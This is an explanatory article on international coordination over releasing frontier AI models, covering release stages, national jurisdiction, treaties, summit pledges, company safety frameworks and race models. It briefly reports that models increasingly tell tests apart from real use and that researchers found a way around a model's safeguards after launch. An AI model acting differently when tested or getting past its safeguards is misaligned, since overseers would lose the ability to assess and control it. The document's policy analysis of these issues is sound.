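# Global coordination on releasing frontier AI models safely: why agreements are slow and enforcement stays national

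## How a frontier AI model is released and who can stop it

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. A few companies build them, most in the United States and China. When a company releases a model (makes it available to people outside the company), customers in most of the world can use it within hours. No worldwide body can order a developer to hold a model back. National governments can forbid a release, but their orders bind only those within their legal reach. The European Union is a partial exception to this national control because its Commission can restrict a model across the whole EU market.

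Governments want this power because a model's skills can be used for both good and harm. A model that finds flaws in software helps the people who repair it and the people who attack it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 experts, several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons.

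### From training to published weights

A model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that the model uses to turn a request into an answer. The developer first trains the model on huge amounts of text, pictures and other data, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Further training then adapts the model to its uses. The scarce resource is compute, the computing power needed to train or run a model, measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of a leading system in the hundreds of millions of dollars.

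At this point the developer can still stop the model by deleting the weights, and a government can do so by cutting off the chips or the electricity. The finished weights are a file, though, so neither step would be enough if a thief had already copied them. Nobody had publicly confirmed such a theft by December 2025, but some research suggests that AI data centres could not withstand the best-equipped attackers.

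Developers use a new model internally before they release it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines this internal use as making a system available only within the organisation that built it. The model often runs with fewer safeguards than customers would get. Some companies keep "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request, and an internal model may be able to change experimental code or start training runs. The company can switch the model off at any time, but doing so does not undo what the model has already contributed to the design of its successor.

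Outsiders would struggle to order a halt to a company's internal use of a model, because that use generates no customer complaints or press reviews, and regulators learn only what the company discloses. When *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) appeared, internal use seemed to have no governance at all. California and New York have since passed laws that cover it, but Kwon and Casper point out that neither statute defines how extensive the use must be before duties apply. Most legal duties still begin when a product reaches the market.

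The next stage is pre-release testing, in which the developer, an outside evaluator or a government agency looks for dangerous abilities or behaviour. Some developers tie their decisions to a capability threshold, a measured level of ability at which agreed duties or limits begin to apply. Stopping is easy at this stage because no customer depends on the model yet.

A good test result is weak evidence that a model is safe, though. In June 2026 the American company Anthropic released a model named Fable 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes thousands of hours of attacks on the model's safeguards before launch, by the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private firms and Anthropic's own staff. Amazon researchers nonetheless reported a way around those safeguards, and their report had led to a government order against the model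 three days after launch. Anthropic considered the bypass minor, because weaker models could find the same software flaws. A newer problem for testers is that models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use.

Many developers then release the model to a few selected users. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, to a small number of partners for defensive security work. Later that month, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the Trump administration had approved, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026). A developer that limits access knows who its users are and can cut any of them off, but it cannot take back what they have already obtained, such as a list of unrepaired flaws in a bank's software.

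General hosted access opens the model to the public. The weights stay on servers that the developer owns or rents, and customers send requests through an app or a programming interface. The operator can still monitor use, slow it down, revoke access, patch the model or retire it, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for graded access.

The Fable 5 episode tested this on a large scale. Anthropic released the model on 9 June and said on 12 June that it had deployed it to hundreds of millions of people. The government's order arrived at 5:21 that afternoon, and by the next day Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) confirmed that the company had shut off both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers. Apart from a partial return of Mythos 5 on 26 June, they stayed off until the government lifted its order on 30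 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says Fable 5 came back on 1 July with a stricter filter. So a developer can withdraw even a very wide hosted release within a day. But users keep the answers they have already received, and a rival can train its own model on a large number of them, a process called distillation. The rival's model keeps working after the original is shut off.

The last step is publishing the weights. Anyone can then download the model, run it on their own machines and alter it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes such a release as one-directional, because a developer can publish a closed model's weights later but can never take back weights it has published. Websites that host the file can remove it, which stops casual users, but determined users will find a copy or already have one. Users can train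 the safeguards away, and nobody has to install the developer's fixes. Tests done before release also lose much of their value, since they covered the original model and not the altered versions.

The largest models need a great deal of compute to run and retrain, which limits misuse somewhat. Tse and colleagues therefore expect misuse of these models to come mainly from well-resourced groups. Open weights also bring benefits a hosted service cannot easily match. Researchers can study the model's internals, hospitals can keep patient data on their own premises, and people in poorer countries can adapt the model to languages its maker ignored.

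If a government stops a hosted model, people can switch to an open-weight one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by less than a year at the end of 2025. The gap was smaller in practical biological knowledge. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites OpenAI's own August 2025 test, in which its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b came within 1.2 percentage points of its frontier closed model.

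*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) offers a way to calculate what refusing to release a model would achieve. It assumes that each group denied the model finds a substitute at a constant rate λ per year, so the average wait is 1/λ years and the chance that the group still has nothing after t years is e^(−λt). If the group could use a released model at once, this probability is also the share of the model's usefulness that a release would add for the group at that date. Commey's baseline sets λ at 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, which gives average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. After one year, a release would add 39% of the model's usefulness for the attackers and 50% for the defenders. For an amateur with no other route (λ near zero), it would add almost all of it.

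The percentages mean little on their own because the rates behind them are assumed. The comparison between groups is more useful, since it shows that withholding a model delays amateurs for a long time but well-funded adversaries for much less. Commey does not conclude that release is better, because misuse by amateurs and the inability to recall a released model can outweigh the gain to defenders.

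### The three states with a hold on a release

Jurisdiction is a state's legal power over persons, goods or acts, and it usually follows the state's territory or market. Up to three states may have jurisdiction over the same release. The home state, where the developer is based, can order the company's managers to hold the model back and punish them if they refuse. The host state, where the data centres are, can disconnect or seize the machines. The market state, where the customers are, can fine the company's local business, bar payments or have network operators block the service.

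Suppose a company in Canada trains a model, runs it on rented servers in Norway, and sells access mostly in Brazil. Brazilian officials decide that the model is too good at breaking into banks' computer systems, and they ban it. Sales in Brazil collapse, but the model remains available elsewhere, including to a thief in a fourth country who wants to rob Brazilian banks. Norway could shut down the servers, but the company would still have the weights and would look for servers elsewhere. Canada has the most power over the company because its staff and offices are there. Yet Canada also has the least reason to act, since it gets the jobs and taxes while the damage occurs in Brazil. If the company has published the weights, each government can do little more than punish people who use or share them within its borders.

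One state often has two of these holds. Reddie (2026) notes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models typically run on servers inside the United States, so only access to their abilities crosses the border. That is why a single American order could take Fable 5 off the market worldwide. The order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it shut out everyone, including Americans. Other governments had no part in the decision. Most states have only the market state's hold, including most middle powers, which are states with diplomatic weight that host few or no leading AI developers.

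A home state's power also has legal limits. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the US Commerce Department based its order on export controls, and a customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains the difficulty of applying those controls to Fable 5. American rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. But someone who types a question into Fable 5 gets an answer and never sees the weights or the code, and the department's export bureau wrote in 2016 that merely potential access to technology is not a release of it. The department could reply that distillation lets a foreign rival extract the technology through the model's answers. However, the rules exempt the machine-readable form of ordinary software,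 even though a patient engineer can work back from it to the original. Lifting the order did not settle whether access to a model is an export. Export rules are even less useful for open weights because, as Reddie observes, nobody can practically contain a file after publication.

### How a treaty comes to bind

In the invented case, Brazil needs Canada to act. When states solve such problems, they do so by binding one another through treaties. The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (UK Treaty Series, 1980), which largely wrote down existing custom, sets out the procedure.

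Negotiators first agree on a treaty's text and adopt it. Adoption requires the consent of all the states that drew up the text or, at an international conference, a two-thirds vote unless the conference chooses another rule. Adoption does not bind any state, so each must then consent to be bound. A signature is enough if the treaty provides for that, but many treaties also require ratification, a formal act by which the state confirms its consent, often after a vote in its parliament. A state that has signed but not yet ratified need only avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose, and that duty ends if it makes clear that it will not join.

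A treaty enters into force on its own terms. If it sets none, every negotiating state must consent first, so one reluctant government can hold up all the others. Even agreed terms can take a long time to meet. The conference that wrote the Vienna Convention finished in May 1969 and Britain ratified in June 1971, but the Convention entered into force only in January 1980, as LegaCarta's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* records. A treaty can take effect much faster if it requires few ratifications. An AI treaty would need that speed because open-weight models trail the frontier by less than a year.

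A treaty in force binds its parties, and a party cannot use its national law to justify breaking it. The treaty creates no obligations for other states without their consent, so a treaty between Brazil and Norway would not bind Canada. A party can withdraw as the treaty's terms allow or with the consent of all parties. If the treaty does not mention withdrawal, a party generally cannot leave unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies that right, and it must then give at least twelve months' notice.

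Governments and developers also make voluntary commitments outside this procedure, and breaking them carries no legal penalty. A declaration is a joint statement that governments do not intend to be legally binding, and a pledge is a developer's published promise.

| | Binding agreement (treaty) | Declaration | Company pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes it | States, in writing, under international law | States, usually at a summit | One or more developers |
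| When it takes effect | On entry into force, for states that have consented | On publication | On publication |
| How to leave | Under the treaty's terms, or by consent of all parties | At any time | By changing the policy |
| Cost of breaking it | Other parties may suspend or end the treaty | Loss of trust | Loss of trust, customers or staff |

Under the Vienna Convention, a written agreement between states is a treaty if international law governs it, whatever its title, so diplomats who want to avoid legal duties choose their verbs carefully. A company cannot join such a treaty, and its pledge becomes legally binding only if a law or contract incorporates it. After the Fable 5 episode, for instance, Anthropic promised American officials expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security. In the same announcement, it asked for strong regulation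 that would apply equally to all frontier developers.

### Why enforcement falls back on states

Enforcement means using legal or material power, such as fines, bans or seizure, to make an actor comply. The Vienna Convention leaves much of the response to a treaty breach to the parties. If one state seriously violates a treaty among many states, the others may unanimously suspend or end it, and a state especially harmed by the breach may suspend it towards the offender. This works tolerably when the treaty exchanges benefits that the offender would lose, but badly when the treaty is meant to keep dangerous models from being released, because suspending it would free even more developers to release theirs.

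International bodies can add pressure, but most have no police or territory of their own. When the UN Security Council imposes sanctions, member states freeze bank accounts and stop ships. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency enter nuclear sites under agreements with the state concerned, and the agency's board reports violations to the Security Council. A country that wins a case at the World Trade Organization may get permission to raise tariffs against the loser, but it has to raise them itself. Governments designed these bodies this way because they were unwilling to let outsiders give orders on their soil. The EU is different because its members have given it direct powers over companies.

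An agency for frontier models would probably work in the same way. It could verify that parties were keeping an agreement and announce that a model had crossed a capability threshold. But only a government with jurisdiction over the developer, the servers or the customers could order that the model be kept from the public.

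## 2023 and 2024: summit declarations and company pledges

In 2023, governments began looking for common rules on frontier models, starting with non-binding texts. In October the G7, a group of seven large democracies, welcomed a code of conduct for AI developers from the Hiroshima process, a round of talks that Japan had opened while it chaired the group. Days later, 28 countries and the EU agreed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in England. In May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a second summit, in Seoul. A treaty followed in September 2024, when the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature.

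| | Who agreed | Testing and release | Force, and what follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima code of conduct | G7 governments, for developers to follow | Tests at several stages, above all before release | Voluntary; no penalty |
| Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU (New Zealand joined later) | Developers have a strong responsibility to test; no condition for release | Not binding; no procedure |
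| Seoul commitments | 16 companies, later 20 | No release if safeguards cannot keep risks below the company's own thresholds | Voluntary; no penalty |
| Council of Europe Convention | 20 states and the EU have signed; only the EU has ratified | States require tests before first use where appropriate | Binding on its parties once in force; they settle disputes by negotiation |

### Hiroshima and Bletchley

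The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* lists eleven actions, the first of which is testing by the developer and by outsiders. Testers should check whether a model can help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and look for hacking skills and signs that it can copy itself or train other models. The code has only one general sentence on holding a model back, which says that developers should not build or deploy systems in ways that pose "substantial risks to safety, security and human rights". It does not define "substantial" or name anyone to decide whether a risk meets that threshold.

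The G7 governments asked developers to follow the code "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches", and promised tools for monitoring compliance.

The monitoring became a questionnaire, which the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich market economies, has run since February 2025. Nineteen organisations answered in the first round, according to the OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency*. In May 2026 the OECD (2026) launched a simpler version, which more than 50 organisations pledged to complete. The OECD register for 30 November shows 35 reports published since the start of October. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and a preparatory school in Korea had reported. The register listed no reports from Meta, xAI or any Chinese developer. Mistral, a French developer, had pledged in May to report but had not yet done so. The OECD publishes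 the answers without reviewing or verifying them, so the register shows little beyond what companies are willing to tell the public.

The main achievement at Bletchley was the list of signatories, which included both the United States and China. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the signatories recognised that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They also agreed that developers of unusually powerful systems have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing. But they only encouraged developers to be open about their plans for measuring and limiting dangerous abilities. The countries resolved to build "respective risk-based policies" and accepted that these might differ with national circumstances. Each government remained free to decide whether to regulate at home.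 The text probably had to be this loose for rivals like the United States and China to both sign it.

### The Seoul promise to hold models back

The Seoul commitments went further, because companies promised not to release a model under certain conditions. The first sixteen signatories included most of the leading American developers, along with Mistral, South Korea's Samsung and Naver, two organisations from Abu Dhabi, and China's Zhipu. MLex (2025) reported that four more joined in February 2025: Nvidia and Magic from the United States, and MiniMax and 01.AI from China. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of China's best-known developers, are not on the list.

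Under *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which AGORA reproduces in its database, each company assesses a model's risks before release and, where appropriate, before and during training. It sets thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable and describes the safeguards that would keep the risk below them. The company commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard can do this.

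A company might set a threshold that none of its models may give an untrained person serious help in making a dangerous virus. If its tests show that a new model can give such help, the company adds filters and tests again. If people can still get the help, it has to shelve the model. But the company writes the threshold itself, and its home government contributes only "as appropriate". The company also runs the tests and decides whether the filters are good enough.

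Governments meant to fill part of this gap themselves. At the same summit, 27 nations agreed to develop shared thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The thresholds would define when a model's abilities, such as helping people build biological or chemical weapons, pose a severe risk if nothing is done to reduce it.

The companies may also change their approach to any of the steps if they explain the change publicly. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who wrote an expert report for the summit, welcomed the pledge but told reporters that it would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures" (Tech Monitor, 2024).

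### How companies kept the pledge

The signatories had promised to publish safety frameworks, which set out their thresholds and procedures, by the Paris summit of February 2025. A month after the summit, twelve of the twenty had done so, according to *Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, an American non-profit that tests models. Ten of the twelve were among the original sixteen signatories, and one of those ten, xAI, had published only a draft. Of the other eight, IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Mistral, Zhipu, MiniMax, 01.AI, the American company Inflection and Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute had published no framework.

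The total had not grown by December 2025, when METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted the same twelve companies. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades developers on safety, still urged Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) to publish full frameworks.

Companies could publish a framework and still miss parts of the pledge. Just after the deadline, the Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, checked the original sixteen companies against each component and concluded that ten had fallen short, including Meta and xAI, even though both had published something. Six companies got an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-. The grades depend on the group's own idea of a good framework, but a much more detailed study also criticizes the frameworks for vague thresholds, as the group did.

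Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve published frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. They took the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave a quotation and a reason for each of the 780 scores. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the Canadian company Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. Low scores are partly to be expected, because the field is young and the criteria come from industries with decades of practice. But a company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most companies could have promised much more by adopting commitments their peers had already made.

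The frameworks are weakest on the decision to stop. Most of the companies wrote that they "may consider" steps such as a pause, or would take them "as appropriate", and often left unclear who would make the final decision. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. Several measured a model's risk against what competitors had already released, which would let the whole industry loosen its standards together. Stelling and colleagues graded only documents, so a company may behave better or worse than its framework suggests.

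It is also unclear whether signing a pledge changes a company's conduct at all. Sixteen companies made voluntary commitments to the White House between July 2023 and July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored the companies and found that the first seven to sign generally did better than those that signed later. The six highest scorers, each with at least 66%, were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that publishes guidance on meeting such commitments. Extra time does not obviously explain the gap, because the first two groups of signatories had both had more than 15 months to publish their documents. The study's hypothesis is that the commitments suited the first group's business practices better. If that is right, high scores mainly reflect which companies were willing to sign early and are weak evidence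 of what signing achieved.

By 2026, the companies with the most developed frameworks were backing away from promises to pause. A Future of Life Institute index, for which seven outside reviewers graded nine developers on 37 indicators, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, and that some of them now made a pause depend on what competitors did.

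*Silent Revision* (2026), a study of changes to safety frameworks, quotes Anthropic's old and new wording. The company had committed to pause training or delay release whenever its models outgrew their required safeguards. In the revised policy, it promises to delay only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Anthropic described its new commitments as more realistic for a company acting alone. It announced that it was removing hard unilateral commitments as a group, but did not mention that they included a promise to delete model weights.

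None of this clearly breaches the Seoul text, which lets companies change their approach if they publish their reasons. The missing notice about deleting weights is harder to reconcile with that text.

The grades deserve some caution. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the method penalises open-weight developers, whose customers choose their own safety controls. That is a fair point about safeguards on a hosted service, but it does not explain why Mistral had published no full framework. Anyone can check the changes to the pause pledges by comparing the texts, without relying on the reviewers' opinions.

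### A treaty with one ratification

The Council of Europe Convention is the only one of the four texts that could create legal duties, though it has not yet created any. It is meant to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Article 16 would oblige parties to require testing before a system's first use, where appropriate, and to consider whether to ban or suspend uses they judge incompatible with those values. The Convention sets no capability threshold and no special rules for frontier models.

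Article 3 narrows the Convention's scope considerably. A party need not apply the Convention to activities that protect its national security interests, provided they respect international law, and the treaty does not cover national defence. A government could therefore treat its spy agency's use of a frontier model as exempt. The Convention also excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing itself could interfere with human rights. This probably exempts much of what a developer does before releasing a model.

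A further gap is that the Convention binds public authorities and companies acting for them, but leaves the treatment of other private companies to each state. A state can apply the Convention's principles and obligations to them or take "other appropriate measures" of its own choosing, as long as these serve the treaty's purpose. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* records different choices. Norway declared that it would apply the obligations to private companies. The EU will do so through its existing AI Act, for companies that sell, supply or use AI systems in the EU. Ukraine chose other measures. If the United States ratified and made Ukraine's choice, the treaty might add very little to the rules American developers already face.

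By 23 October 2026, the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan had signed the Convention, and China had not. The only ratification was the EU's, received on 15 May (Council of Europe, 2026). The Convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so at least three of the remaining four must come from members. The Convention enters into force on the first day of the month following a three-month period after the last required ratification. If all four had arrived on 10 December 2026, it would have entered into force on 1 April 2027.

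### Institutes that test but cannot block

Britain, the United States and others were quicker to set up AI safety institutes, public bodies that study and test frontier models. At Bletchley, four major developers agreed to open their systems to testing before release. By late April 2024, three of the four had not given the British institute the promised access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). The institute had no legal power to require it. The British government told Computer Weekly that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves" when asked whether voluntary commitments were enough.

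Developers gave the institute access to some later models, including Fable 5, but the US Commerce Department held the power to stop that model.

In Seoul ten countries and the EU had also promised to cooperate on the science of AI safety. This led to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which began work in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. China is not a member. In their mission statement the institutes called themselves technical organisations and planned joint tests, common methods and the sharing of results "as appropriate". They gave the network no power over developers, and, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *The AI Safety Institute Network*, each government decides what its own institute is for. The European Commission can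 restrict a model, but that power comes from EU law, not from its membership of the network.

In December 2025 the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the new name reflects the group's changing priorities. Hersey and Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name*, described it as part of a wider series of such changes. The network had never had a regulatory role, so it lost no powers when it was renamed.

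The work has become more concrete since then. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, describes the network's first joint guidance, which the network completed for a meeting in Seoul in 2026. The guidance covers how outside evaluators should choose tests, keep results comparable and draw out a model's full abilities. Without comparable results, two institutes can test the same model with different settings and reach different answers, which would make any shared threshold useless. The guidance does not settle how much of an ability is too much, which the 27 nations had set out to do at the earlier Seoul summit. In a companion paper, France's institute advises evaluators who are short of time to ask first what decision a test will inform. For a frontier model, the developer usually makes that decision.

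### Shared practice, or a substitute for law

The main argument for starting with soft commitments is speed. METR's *Published company policies* dates the first version of Anthropic's framework to September 2023. Eighteen months later, twelve companies had a framework, while the Convention still has only one ratification after more than two years.

Lawmakers then made use of the frameworks companies had written, which would hardly have been possible in 2023, when almost none existed. Stelling and colleagues note that developers who sign the EU's code of practice must give regulators a framework that meets set criteria. California requires large developers to publish a framework and can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate it.

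Critics reply that the pledges gave governments a reason to wait. The G7 had called its code a stopgap, and in July 2026 Axios reported that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement. It is hard to show that the pledges caused the delay, because nobody knows what parliaments would have passed without them. The British government's answer to Computer Weekly fits the criticism, but it comes from only one ministry.

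The record supports the favourable view for testing methods and publication, where companies gave up little and the practices spread, but not for the decision to hold back a model, which can make a developer lose its lead. Four of the leading developers loosened their promise to do so within about two years of the Seoul summit. The laws that build on the frameworks have some of the same weakness. California can fine a developer for breaking its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues find it legally unclear what counts as a violation, and a promise only to "consider" a pause is hard to violate.

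## 2025: competition comes first, and why developers release quickly

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that had made none of the Seoul promises, published the weights of R1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. Anyone could download it. R1 performed nearly as well as o1, a model of the same type that OpenAI had previewed four months earlier, so American developers now had a close rival. DeepSeek had estimated that the final training run of R1's base model cost about $5.6 million, not counting earlier research and experiments. A week after R1's release, Nvidia, whose chips most American developers use, lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day.

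Donald Trump returned to the White House on the day R1 appeared and revoked the 2023 executive order that required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. A new order on 23 January made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance".

### The Paris summit

France hosted the next AI summit on 10 and 11 February and named it the AI Action Summit. *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the new name as a move away from safety and towards the adoption of AI. More than 1,000 people from over 100 countries attended, whereas Britain had capped the Bletchley meeting at 100 people. France wanted investors and announced commitments of more than €109 billion. The large attendance suited that aim but made a specific agreement harder to reach.

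Sixty-one countries and regional blocs, including China, signed the final statement. It called for AI to be open, inclusive and sustainable as well as "safe, secure and trustworthy" (DW, 2025). CSIS lists three concrete promises: an AI platform and incubator to narrow the digital divide, more work on AI's environmental effects, and a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs. None concerns the testing or release of frontier models. The statement also says countries "must have ownership of their transition strategies" (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025), which left each government as free as it had been after Bletchley.

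The United States and Britain did not sign the statement, for different reasons. A British spokesperson told the Financial Times that it "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address harder questions of national security. The American delegation reportedly objected to the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that hasty legislation could kill AI and criticised European rules that burden American companies. He said the United States would work with partners, but on its own terms and not with authoritarian regimes that use AI for censorship and surveillance. A more detailed text on global governance might have won over Britain, but it would probably have strengthened the American objection.

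The governments that signed were competing too. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, told the summit that leadership in AI was still "up for grabs" and announced public money that would bring planned European investment to €200 billion. Several companies had just published the safety frameworks they had promised in Seoul, but they showed new products at the summit, and CSIS notes that none presented its framework there. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the summit a "missed opportunity".

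The statement was not binding, so no country escaped a legal duty by not signing. But by not signing, the United States, where most frontier companies are based, signaled to developers that it would not ask them to slow down for the sake of a common rule.

### A game with two developers

A developer does not have to be reckless to release a model early in these conditions. A small game with invented numbers shows why.

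Developers A and B each have a new model ready, and each can test it fully or ship it early. If both do the same, they share the market and earn 5 each. If only one ships early, it wins customers and earns 8, while the other earns 2. Each model shipped early adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a serious accident, such as an AI-assisted attack on hospitals that turns the public against the industry. The accident would cost each developer 20, whichever model caused it.

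If A alone ships early, the chance of an accident is 10% and each developer expects to lose 2, which leaves A with 6 and B with 0. If both ship early, the chance is 20% and each expects to lose 4, which leaves each with 1.

| | B tests fully | B ships early |
|---|---|---|
| A tests fully | A 5, B 5 | A 0, B 6 |
| A ships early | A 6, B 0 | A 1, B 1 |

If B tests, A earns 5 by testing and 6 by shipping. If B ships, A earns 0 by testing and 1 by shipping. So A ships either way. B reasons the same way, and both earn 1 when they could have earned 5 by testing. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

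Shipping early always adds 3 in sales, all taken from the rival. It costs the shipper 2 in expected accident losses and the rival another 2, which the shipper ignores. If the shipper had to pay for both, releasing early would leave it 1 worse off, so it would test instead. The table also leaves out everyone outside the two companies, such as the patients in those hospitals.

A regulator could penalise early shipping. The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance that the developer has to pay it. If it is above 1 for both developers, both will test. A fine of 10 that only one offender in twenty pays has an expected penalty of 0.5, which is too low to change what they do. When both test, they earn 5 each and pay no fines, so a developer can sincerely ask for a rule that it would not follow alone, as several American developers did in 2026.

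If only A's government imposes the penalty, A tests and B still ships. A's country becomes safer, since the chance of an accident falls from 20% to 10%. But its developer's payoff drops from 1 to 0 while the foreign rival's rises from 1 to 6, and a finance minister will notice that loss sooner than the benefit of an avoided accident. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) observes that regulation can sometimes control a race to the bottom, but that this is hard beyond the borders of a sovereign state. A large market such as the EU can reduce this disadvantage by fining foreign developers that sell there.

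The result also depends on how bad the accident would be. If it sets each developer back by C, a developer that ships early gains 3 and loses 0.1 × C, so shipping early is worthwhile only if C is below 30. If C is higher, testing is better whatever the rival does, and the developers need no regulator.

But developers have to guess C. Suppose the true cost is 40, and A guesses correctly while B guesses 20. A tests and B ships. A's true expected result is −2 and B's is 4, although both would have had 5 if B had tested. If both guess 20, both ship, and each has a true expected result of −3. Disagreement about the risk can therefore be enough to sustain a race, even among developers who would all test if they knew the true cost. Test results that every developer trusts could partly substitute for a penalty.

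### What the published models assume

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models such a race between n teams trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. Its AI then works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams.

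Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But it also adds a risk of ε in the one case out of n where it would have won anyway. The gain and loss balance at s = μ/(en), so the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. With μ = 1 and full enmity (e = 1), the chance of disaster is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. Halving enmity to e = 0.5 reduces it to zero for two teams.

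In this model, when the same two fully hostile teams learn each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, because a leader with a close follower cuts safety to stay in front. But Armstrong and colleagues assume one race with one winner, in which each team sets its safety level once. Frontier developers sell competing models at the same time and release new ones every few months, so they can react to each other.

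Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, allow for such reactions. In their model, two firms can change their speed of development at any time, from a full pause to a maximum. Safety knowledge grows at a fixed rate, and a disaster can happen only while the leading firm's capability is ahead of that knowledge. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. The firms race if the danger is low and hold back without any government telling them to if it is high. At intermediate levels of danger, both outcomes are stable, and which one occurs depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

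Repeating the small game shows how this can work. Suppose A and B play it again with every new model. Each tests until the other ships early, then ships early itself from then on. The first to ship early gains 1 once, then loses 4 at every later release. If there is at least a 20% chance after each release that another will follow, both do better to keep testing. If the rival notices one release late, the first to ship early gains twice, and the chance has to be at least about 45%. Fudenberg and Koh similarly find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until deployment. The finding in *Racing to the Precipice* that knowledge is dangerous depends on the assumption that teams cannot respond to what they learn.

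The consequences of losing also matter. Suppose falling behind would ruin a developer, so that a lone tester earns −10 instead of 2 before any accident, and an accident subtracts 50. If B tests, A prefers to test (5 against 3). If B ships, A prefers to ship (−5 against −15). Both do best when both test, but each will test only if it is sure the other will. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) questions the common belief that a large enough disaster would deter early deployment, and argues that actors who see second place as infinitely bad will rationally dismantle their safeguards. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) is more hopeful about rivalry between states. In its model, a state that loses safely receives 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. When W is small, second place is nearly as good as first, and a moratorium can serve both states' self-interest.

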